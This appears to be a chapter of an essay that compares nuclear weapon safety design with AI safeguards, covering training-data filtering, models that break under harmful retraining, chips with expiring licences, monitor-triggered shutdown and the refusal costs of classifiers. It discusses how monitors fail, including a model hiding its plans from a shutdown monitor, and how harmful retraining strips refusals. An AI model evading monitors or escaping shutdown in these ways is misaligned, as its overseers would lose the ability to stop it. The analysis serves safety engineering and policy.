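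A safeguard that uses no AI when it runs may still contain mistakes that an AI introduced while building it. If one model writes the fixed rules, checks them for errors and judges the agent's actions, the same misunderstanding could affect every stage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises this concern about software that AI writes, defends and tests. The furnace interlock is better protected because its flame sensor measures something physical, but an AI that designed the interlock and also monitored the agent could overlook the same danger in both jobs.

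Developers can find some common causes of failure by testing their safeguards together instead of one at a time. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests of a pair without a joint failure would support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of joint failure. However, Yang's experiment did not include an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, and someone who knows how they work can look for actions that all of them miss.

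## Whether an AI model can have a weak link

Safeguards that normally fail independently can still all fail in a severe enough accident. In a nuclear weapon, the weak link is designed to fail before the other safeguards do, which disables the weapon. An AI model with an equivalent part would lose the ability to take the dangerous action before its filters and monitors failed, whatever shared flaw caused them to fail.

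Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a ceiling sprinkler, which melts early in a fire and lets the water flow long before the heat can damage the steel head. The tube needs no smoke detector, because the heat that makes the fire dangerous also melts the tube. A weapon's weak link works in much the same way, except that its failure stops something instead of starting it. It meets four conditions:

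1. The weapon can't detonate without it.
2. The stress that threatens the barriers and strong links also destroys it.
3. It fails before they do.
4. The failure is permanent.

Four AI safeguards look somewhat like weak links. A developer can train a model without dangerous knowledge, or build it to break if someone retrains it for harmful use. The model can run on chips that stop when a licence expires, or an alarm can shut it down.

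### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether a language model stays ignorant of a subject if its training data leaves that subject out. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, on 550 billion word pieces. For the strictest version, a program removed every document that contained at least two terms connected with biological threats. This took out 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a less strict version, a small AI classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to 5%.

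The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On one of two tests of threat-related biology, they did no better than chance.

The team retrained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models still lagged after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million word pieces, whereas protections that developers add after training had typically lasted a few hundred steps at most. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is few in absolute terms. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text, as a company might do for innocent reasons, restored none of the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the protections added after training.

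This is a strong result, but the safeguard isn't a weak link, because a weak link is present and working until an accident destroys it, and the filtered model lacks the knowledge from the start. Filtering is more like keeping the fissile capsule in a separate container, as crews did with early bombs. No accident can set off a part that isn't there, so safety doesn't depend on parts failing in the right order.

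As with the capsule, the main limit is that someone can put the missing part back. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information in a document it was given. They suggest that a company running its own model could use this by connecting the model to a restricted library only for trusted users, much as a crew inserted the capsule only when it might be needed.

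Filtering also works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can't remove general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model can learn these without precise facts. An agent also doesn't need specialised knowledge to delete a company's records.

It is unclear how well filtering will work for the most capable models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper that used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But it warns that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 dangerous documents and the filter catches 99% of them. A small model might learn almost nothing from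 the remaining 100, but a much more capable one might learn the skill from them.

Developers don't necessarily filter for such specific dangers yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training text, and leaves detection of specific harms to future work.

### Models that break under harmful retraining

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and a little harmful retraining can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed models that people could adapt to useful tasks but not to a chosen harmful one. During training, they repeatedly simulated someone adapting the model to the harmful task, then adjusted the model so that the adaptation would work poorly.

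In a small demonstration, the useful task was identifying a person's profession from a biography, and the task to block was identifying the person's gender. After retraining, the protected model identified gender about as poorly as a model that had started from random numbers.

The model that Henderson and colleagues called "self-destructing" was only hard to train on the blocked task, and nothing in it destroyed itself. They aimed to make misuse more expensive, not impossible, and they had to know in advance which task to block.

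Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, came closer to a weak link. Their method, SEAM, ties a model's harmful and ordinary abilities together so that improving one damages the other. Retraining changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its error on the new examples. If a step follows the harmful examples, the effect on ordinary text is about

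change in ordinary error ≈ −η × |h| × |o| × cos θ

Here η is the size of the step, h and o are the gradients of the harmful and ordinary errors (the directions in which each error rises fastest), and θ is the angle between them. If the gradients are at right angles, cos θ is zero and harmful retraining doesn't affect ordinary ability. SEAM pushes the gradients towards opposite directions, where cos θ is −1 and every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

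Before any retraining, the protected model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original. After harmless retraining, it scored within four points of the original on each of four new tasks, so it tolerated ordinary changes as a weak link must tolerate a hot day. After mild harmful retraining, it still gave few harmful answers. After the most intense retraining, its average on the general tests fell below 30%, and its scores on some of them were close to those from guessing.

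This meets the first two conditions well. The harmful function needs the part that breaks, because a model that can't write a coherent sentence can't explain how to make a poison. The retraining that wears away the model's refusals also breaks that part.

Wang and colleagues also tested the order of failure, in effect running a software version of the thermal race. They counted the protection as beaten only if a model became harmful and kept a general score above 30%, and no attack in their main comparison met both conditions. However, their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested the method on very large ones.

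Unlike melting points, the gradients can change direction as the model changes, and the formula for SEAM holds only for small steps from the released model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six other defences against harmful retraining. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than it was at release, so most of these defences delay harmful retraining but don't prevent it.

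The protection also works only against retraining. If a user gets a harmful answer through prompting, the model's parameters don't change and it keeps working, just as a weapon's heat-sensitive weak link stays intact when exposed to stray electricity.

A developer might prefer to break only part of the model's ability. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that many kinds of harmful answer depend on one mechanism. Its experiments removed selected parameters from three models, a method called pruning, and then retrained the models on harmless text. The pruned models were 32% to 88% less harmful than unpruned ones given the same retraining, and the reduction was smallest in the largest model.

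If a model needs some part to give harmful answers but not useful ones, a developer could in principle make that part fragile. Pruning instead removes the part in advance, as in the capsule approach. Some harmfulness remained after pruning, which suggests either that the pruning missed some of the mechanism or that the models can partly do without it.

### Chips with expiring licences

A large model needs powerful chips, so another approach is to make the chips stop. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a design called offline licensing:

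1. A regulator issues a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature, the chip's name and the serial number. It records the number so that nobody can use the licence twice.
3. A meter counts down as the chip works.
4. At zero, the chip stops until it receives a new licence.

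Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a milder version, in which the chip slows down instead of stopping.

The design shares one advantage with a weak link. The chip stops if the regulator does nothing, so nobody has to notice a problem or send a command.

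But the licence runs down as the chip does work, and harmful work uses it up no faster than useful work. If a model starts to misbehave at a random moment during a seven-day licence, the chip will run for another three and a half days on average, while an agent could empty a bank account in minutes.

Shorter licences would help, but the hardware may limit how many a chip can accept. The most secure place to record used licences is memory that can change only once, and Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If a chip could accept only 100 licences over five years, each would have to last about 18 days.

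The regulator also has to decide whether to renew the chip's licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, separates a fast meter on the chip from a slow process that issues licences. It calls the judgement of whether harm has occurred "the part hardware cannot produce". If nobody has noticed the harm by the renewal date, the chip gets another licence and keeps running.

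*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "controllable pause button", so the stop is meant to be temporary. That is useful for a government, but a weak link is designed to fail permanently. An expiring licence is closer to the coded locks that prevent deliberate misuse of a weapon, since it controls who may use the chip and for how long.

As of late 2026, these licences are still a proposal. The US Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are, to stop them from being smuggled to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose between methods such as inspections and location signals. A briefing by the bill's supporters, also titled *The Chip Security Act*,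 quotes a clause saying the bill does not require a "kill switch".

Even location checks are disputed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", while a congressman who backs the bill says Nvidia's staff told him they could do it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package on 3 December. Those bills concern sales to China, so passing them would not give any chip an expiring licence.

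### Shutdown on an alarm

An AI model can be shut down on an official's order or automatically. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports on a US proposal from July that covers models costing at least $100 million to train. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow a model down or shut it off, with fines of up to $20 million a day. An automatic shutdown relies instead on a monitor that cuts the model off when something looks wrong.

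This is faster, but it depends on several things working at the right moment. The monitor has to notice the problem, its message has to arrive and the switch has to act. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, and the message and the switch each fail 1% of the time. The chance that the model keeps running is

1 − (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 12%

An engineer can improve on this by reversing the signal, so that the monitor sends a constant "all clear" and the model shuts down whenever the signal stops. A cut cable or a dead battery then causes a shutdown instead of preventing one. If this removed every failure of the message and the switch, the risk would fall from 12% to 10%. The remaining 10% comes from cases where the monitor is working normally but sends the "all clear" because it has not detected the danger.

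A sprinkler tube melts sooner in a hotter fire, so a worse fire can't make it less likely to respond. A more severe problem can make an alarm less likely to trigger a shutdown, because a model that is better at hiding its plans is both more dangerous and harder for a monitor to catch. Such a model puts the barriers under more stress while making the shutdown less reliable, whereas a weak link needs to become more reliable as the stress increases.

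The shutdown can't be permanent because there will be false alarms. If a company runs 10,000 agents and each sets off one false alarm a year, about 27 will stop every day. The company will want to restart them, so somebody has to decide each time whether the alarm was real. Weapon designers avoid this problem because a weapon doesn't have to work after an accident.

### Copies and backups

None of the four safeguards meets all the conditions.

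| Safeguard | Does the harm need it? | Does the same stress destroy it? | Does it fail first? | Is the failure permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Only for harms that need special knowledge | No, it is absent from the start | Does not apply | It lasts through ordinary retraining, but people can supply the knowledge |
| Self-destructing model | Yes, the harm needs general ability | Yes, but only if the stress is harmful retraining | Yes, in tests on small models | Perhaps for the damaged copy, not for others |
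| Expiring licence | Yes, if every suitable chip has one | No, ordinary use runs it down | Only if it expires before the harm | No, a new licence restarts the chip |
| Shutdown on an alarm | Yes, the model can't act while it is off | No, a monitor has to notice | Only if the monitor is quick enough | No, the operator can restart the model |

The self-destructing model comes closest to a weak link. Its main weakness is that the loss may not be permanent. Wang and colleagues report that a damaged model is extremely hard to restore, but damaging one copy leaves the others unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues quote a warning from the International AI Safety Report that once a model is available for download, nobody can withdraw all the existing copies.

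Copies also undermine the order of failure. Suppose harmful retraining ruins a self-destructing model 99 times in 100. With n copies and independent results, the chance that at least one becomes harmful and still works is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The probability is 1% for one copy and about 50% for at least one of 69 copies. Most strong links avoid this problem by locking after one wrong signal, but a downloaded file has no record of what happened to the other copies.

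Keeping a model on the developer's own computers reduces the number of copies but doesn't make destruction permanent. A company that has spent $100 million on training will keep backups in case a disk fails. These backups serve the "always" requirement, but they would also let the company, or anyone who gained control of its systems, restore a model that a safeguard had deleted.

A weak link therefore has to be in something that nobody can copy. Petrie's list of security features for AI chips includes one that would automatically destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. This could meet all four conditions for the chip, since tampering that threatens the licence lock would also destroy the chip, permanently and before the lock failed. It would not stop a model from misbehaving on a properly licensed chip, and the model's file could still run elsewhere.

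The same approach could protect the agent that pays a family's bills. Suppose the only key that can authorise large payments is inside a sealed device that never reveals it and erases it if anyone forces open or overheats the case. The agent could copy itself, but no copy could make a large payment without the key. If the key were erased, the family would have to ask the bank for a new one, just as the owner of a burned weapon would have to replace the weak link. Like the bank's interlock, the device would still authorise a fraudulent payment if the agent persuaded the family to approve it.

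## What the nuclear record shows, and what safety costs in usefulness

No US nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but this is weak evidence that ENDS works, because the same was true before ENDS existed. The design entered the stockpile only in 1977, in one version of the Air Force's B61 bomb. The last nuclear weapon accident that Weaver describes came three years later at Damascus, Arkansas, when a repairman dropped a wrench socket down the silo of a Titan II missile, causing a fuel leak. The vapour exploded eight and a half hours later and killed one person. The warhead survived intact, but its designers had finished it long before ENDS existed.

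Fires and crashes near weapons have continued since 1980, but Weaver knows of none that damaged a weapon. Almost all the evidence about how ENDS would perform in a severe accident therefore comes from laboratory tests, computer models and the known properties of materials.

### What a clean record can support

The calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 18% on the chance of detonation per weapon for the fifteen weapons in the accidents from Goldsboro to Thule. Weapons aboard the same bomber went through the same crash, so it may be fairer to count four tests rather than fifteen, which raises the limit to 53%. Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said of the Challenger space shuttle that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

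Nobody could use the record to compare the old designs with ENDS either. Suppose a weapon has a one in 1,000 chance of detonating in an accident without ENDS and a one in a million chance with it. The chance of getting through 50 accidents without a detonation would be about 95% for the old design and 99.995% for the new one, so that outcome would be only 1.05 times as likely with a design that is 1,000 times safer.

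The record is better evidence about ordinary handling, because every weapon goes through it. Three physicists led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University reviewed the safety of the stockpile for the House Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), mentions more than 1,000 vehicle trips and a million miles of weapon transport a year. If 50,000 weapons have completed their service lives without an accidental detonation, the chance of one per weapon lifetime is probably below one in 17,000. That rules out a serious everyday danger, but one in 17,000 is still 60,000 times the Walske limit for normal environments.

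The Drell panel also found that estimates of the risk had risen even though there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Faster computers had recently allowed the laboratories to simulate a detonation in three dimensions instead of two. The new results showed that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. They also showed, as no accident had, that some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than anyone had believed.

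The panel therefore wanted those who said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof. It warned against complacency even about a "successful—and lucky" system. The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie's paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes Sagan's objection to relying on "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

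### Thirteen years to reach half the stockpile

By the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers knew how to make the older weapons safer. According to Stevens, Bob Peurifoy, who directed weapon development, proposed adding ENDS to four types of bomb. When the proposal reached Sandia's senior managers in February 1974, some were indifferent and two vice presidents opposed it. They argued that it would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

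Peurifoy and his own vice president, Glenn Fowler, went to the government anyway. In November 1974, Fowler sent a letter recommending that the country retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others over the next decade. The letter also recommended that, until then, aircraft carry these weapons on alert only for missions that national security absolutely required. Stevens describes the response as mostly delaying actions, such as demands for detailed safety studies.

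A presidential task group later found it distressing that modifications had not begun until 1984, although the technical means had been known since 1973. By 1990, 13 years after the first bomb with ENDS, only 52% of the stockpile had it. The Drell panel reported that the rest did not meet the 1968 criteria.

One of the worst cases was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Engineers worried that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a parked bomber, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. They had been raising such concerns since 1974. Stevens, who took part in the dispute, recalls that in 1988 officials from the two responsible departments exchanged letters that avoided the problem. In April 1989, Senator John Glenn happened to hear Peurifoy's briefing while campaigning for a colleague in New Mexico, and offered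 to raise it with the new Secretary of Energy. The Washington Post reported the dispute in May 1990, and the Secretary of Defense took the missile off alert in June.

The Drell panel wanted future warnings to travel faster. It objected that the service that would use a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and that most of their members reported to that service. Its seven recommendations about the process were to:

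- create "red teams", independent of the designers, to look for dangers in every weapon and take unresolved disputes as high as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy;
- set up an expert advisory committee reporting directly to both Secretaries;
- give the two departments' nuclear weapon offices more authority and direct access to their Secretaries;
- open a key safety post to civilians, because the active officer who held it had to chair a committee that included more senior officers;
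- let the Department of Energy's representative chair the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the two departments, whenever it discussed safety;
- train new officials, most of whom had never seen a nuclear explosion;
- issue a joint policy on safety and have the laboratories compete to design the safest possible warheads.

Four more recommendations concerned the weapons themselves. The panel wanted ENDS in every weapon. It also wanted bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft to have an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident and a fire-resistant shell around the plutonium. It recommended that the government review whether to keep missiles without such features, collect the missing safety data before developing new weapons, and make safety the weapon programme's top priority. The panel saw no technical reason to delay the changes to existing weapons.

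It did not expect those changes to prove that the weapons met the Walske criteria. It judged that confirming a risk of one in a million for every contingency was physically impossible. It advised looking for the largest remaining dangers and removing them.

### Why the services resisted

The Army objected to safety switches mainly because they might make weapons less reliable. In the late 1950s, Sandia wanted to add a switch to the warhead of the Jupiter missile that would complete the arming circuit only after sensing the forces of flight. Stevens recounts that an Army officer objected because the switch might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment during re-entry. Sandia reversed the switch so it worked during launch instead. The Air Force accepted such switches, but the Army "never did accept" the need for them.

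The Army had some reason to worry. An early mechanical safety device had worked in tests in ordinary air, but the lack of oxygen inside a sealed weapon affected the device's sliding metal surfaces, and its spring-driven motor could no longer turn them. A switch that jams at random once in 1,000 times accounts for only a tenth of the allowed failure rate of one dud in 100, but a design flaw like this one can disable every weapon of a type. The repairs were expensive, and Stevens says the Navy was slow to forgive the engineers.

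Cost was also an obstacle. Borrie, drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, writes that in the 1970s the Air Force resisted Sandia's proposals because it preferred to spend its budget on new weapons. The Drell panel called ENDS "relatively simple and inexpensive", whereas Weaver describes the changes to old weapons as drastic and expensive. Both can be right, because designing a barrier into a new weapon is much cheaper than taking apart thousands of finished weapons to add one.

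Other safety features reduced what a weapon could do. The less sensitive explosive contains about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. To use it on the Trident II submarine missile, the Navy would have had to accept a modestly lower yield per warhead, perhaps 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. In 1983, officials decided to keep the more sensitive explosive, judging its extra danger insignificant because submarine bases are isolated. The Drell panel thought this decision should be reconsidered now that the Cold War was ending. If arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a safer version could fly farther than the existing one.

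### Organisations and passive design

Sagan doubted that better equipment could solve the problem. He drew on "normal accidents theory", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. In Borrie's summary, redundant safeguards can make a system less safe, because they encourage people to take more risks and add interactions that operators can't foresee.

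Secrecy makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Elise Rowan's chapter in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015) cites Sagan's view that strict discipline and isolation can encourage excessive loyalty, disdain for outside experts and even cover-ups. Stevens gives the example of a Sandia engineer who reviewed past accidents in the late 1950s and found little data, no deep understanding of what had happened and no suitable way for the military to tell Sandia about future accidents.

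Schlosser adds that leaders often ignored the engineers who did understand the danger. The dispute over the SRAM-A is strong evidence for this, but the military was not the only obstacle. Opposition also came from vice presidents at Sandia, a laboratory that was responsible for safety but also had a reputation to protect.

Sandia's engineers have a good reply to part of this criticism. Weaver stresses that ENDS is passive and fails safe, so nobody has to notice the danger or follow a procedure. A strong link stays shut even if the crew doesn't know what is on board. In 2007, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and the weapons were out of proper custody for 36 hours. Rowan points out that if the plane had crashed, the crew would not have known to start the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons.

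The reply also weakens Sagan's point about redundancy. A second strong link adds another barrier in the same path and needs no operator, so it is less likely to cause confusion than a second alarm. But much of Sagan's evidence concerns false warnings and the risk of launching by mistake. In 1980, a faulty computer chip gave US operators a false warning of a massive Soviet attack. If leaders had believed it and ordered a launch, the crews would have sent the correct unique signals, and ENDS would have let the weapons work.

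Passive design also depends on people long before an accident, because someone has to pay for it, build it correctly and remember why it is there. ENDS makes a weapon less dependent on the people handling it, but no less dependent on the organisations that own and design it. Weaver reports that the laboratories lost much of their experience after they stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s. When work began on an updated submarine warhead in the mid-2000s, new engineers had to track down the reasons for earlier safety choices.

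### Refused requests and extra computing

For an AI developer, enforcing "never" means refusing some harmless requests, using more computing and delaying releases. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are a well-measured example of this tradeoff. They are AI models that screen conversations with another model for help with dangerous subjects, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a written "constitution" that describes what they should allow and block.

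In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the extra refusals and computing limited how widely Anthropic could use the system.

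The rate sounds low next to a weapon's allowance of one dud in 100, but poor reliability harms a weapon's owner only in a war. An AI company's customers encounter it every day and can switch to a competitor.

Cunningham and colleagues greatly reduced both costs. One step was to screen every conversation with a cheap classifier and send only the suspicious ones to an expensive one. The average cost is

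c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers and f is the share of conversations that the first one passes on. In one version, the cheap classifier cost a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of conversations. The total was therefore about 43% of the cost of using the expensive classifier for everything.

The final version starts with a check that takes even less computing. It reads the activity the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used 40 times less computing than the single large classifier the team started with. That classifier used about 50% more computing than the 2025 design. If the 2025 figure of 23.7% is a fair guide, the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model. This is a rough conversion, because the classifiers protected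 different models.

The team also found the new system harder to defeat than the earlier ones, so some of the original drawbacks came from inefficient design and were avoidable. The improvement took about a year. A company that runs its own model can give a better filter to every user at once, whereas the nuclear laboratories had to modify weapons one by one. The company loses this advantage once people download the model, because it can't make them install the new filter.

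Even if a filter blocks only 0.05% of conversations, most of those it blocks may be harmless. Suppose a model handles a billion conversations a day and one in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. The filter would block 500,000 conversations a day, and at most 1,000 of them could be real attempts, so at least 499 in every 500 would be blocked by mistake.

The mistakes would also affect some people far more than others. If 1% of conversations concern chemistry or biology and all the refusals come from these, a refusal rate of 0.05% overall means a rate of 5% in those conversations, which someone developing a vaccine might find intolerable. A developer that extended the method to ten subjects, each adding refusals in 0.05% of all conversations, would refuse about 0.5% of all conversations, more than the 2025 system did for one subject.

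### The 2026 release pause

When a developer's filters aren't good enough for a new model, it has to delay the release or accept more risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

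The release pause gives up a lot of usefulness for safety. A refusal rate of 0.05% inconveniences a few users, but a pause denies everyone the new model, including people whose work has nothing to do with weapons. Models already on sale remain as useful as before, however. The Air Force had a harder choice with the SRAM-A, because withdrawing it meant giving up a weapon that its war plans relied on.

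It is unclear how much the delays will improve safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland, who writes for the group, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. This criticism applies more to the training delay than to the release pause, which can still prevent misuse of a particular model while its filters are weak.

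### Who sets the limit and who pays

The government that set the nuclear safety limits was also the customer, and Congress funded the changes to the weapons needed to meet them. Sandia did not lose sales when a safety switch made a bomb more expensive.

AI developers mostly choose their own limits, which use computing, cause delays and lose them customers. Nobody outside Anthropic decided whether a 0.05% refusal rate was acceptable or how good the filters must be before the pause ends. If a developer chooses badly, much of the harm may fall on people who never used its model. Amodei acknowledges in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but a competitor can take the customers a cautious company gives up.

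The nuclear case is a reason not to assume that a government will do much better. The department that set the limits also wanted range, yield and weapons ready for immediate use, and for more than 20 years it kept weapons that did not meet its own criteria. But because those criteria were written down, the Drell panel could report exactly what share of the stockpile failed to meet them. An outsider can't do this for an AI company that has no fixed limit and writes its own safety reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

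Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit how quickly AI can improve itself, and control the pace of the most advanced development. It would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators resemble the Drell panel's red teams, but access alone may not be enough. Sandia's engineers knew the SRAM-A's warhead as well as anyone, but they had no authority to ground the missile, so getting it off alert took them about 15 years.
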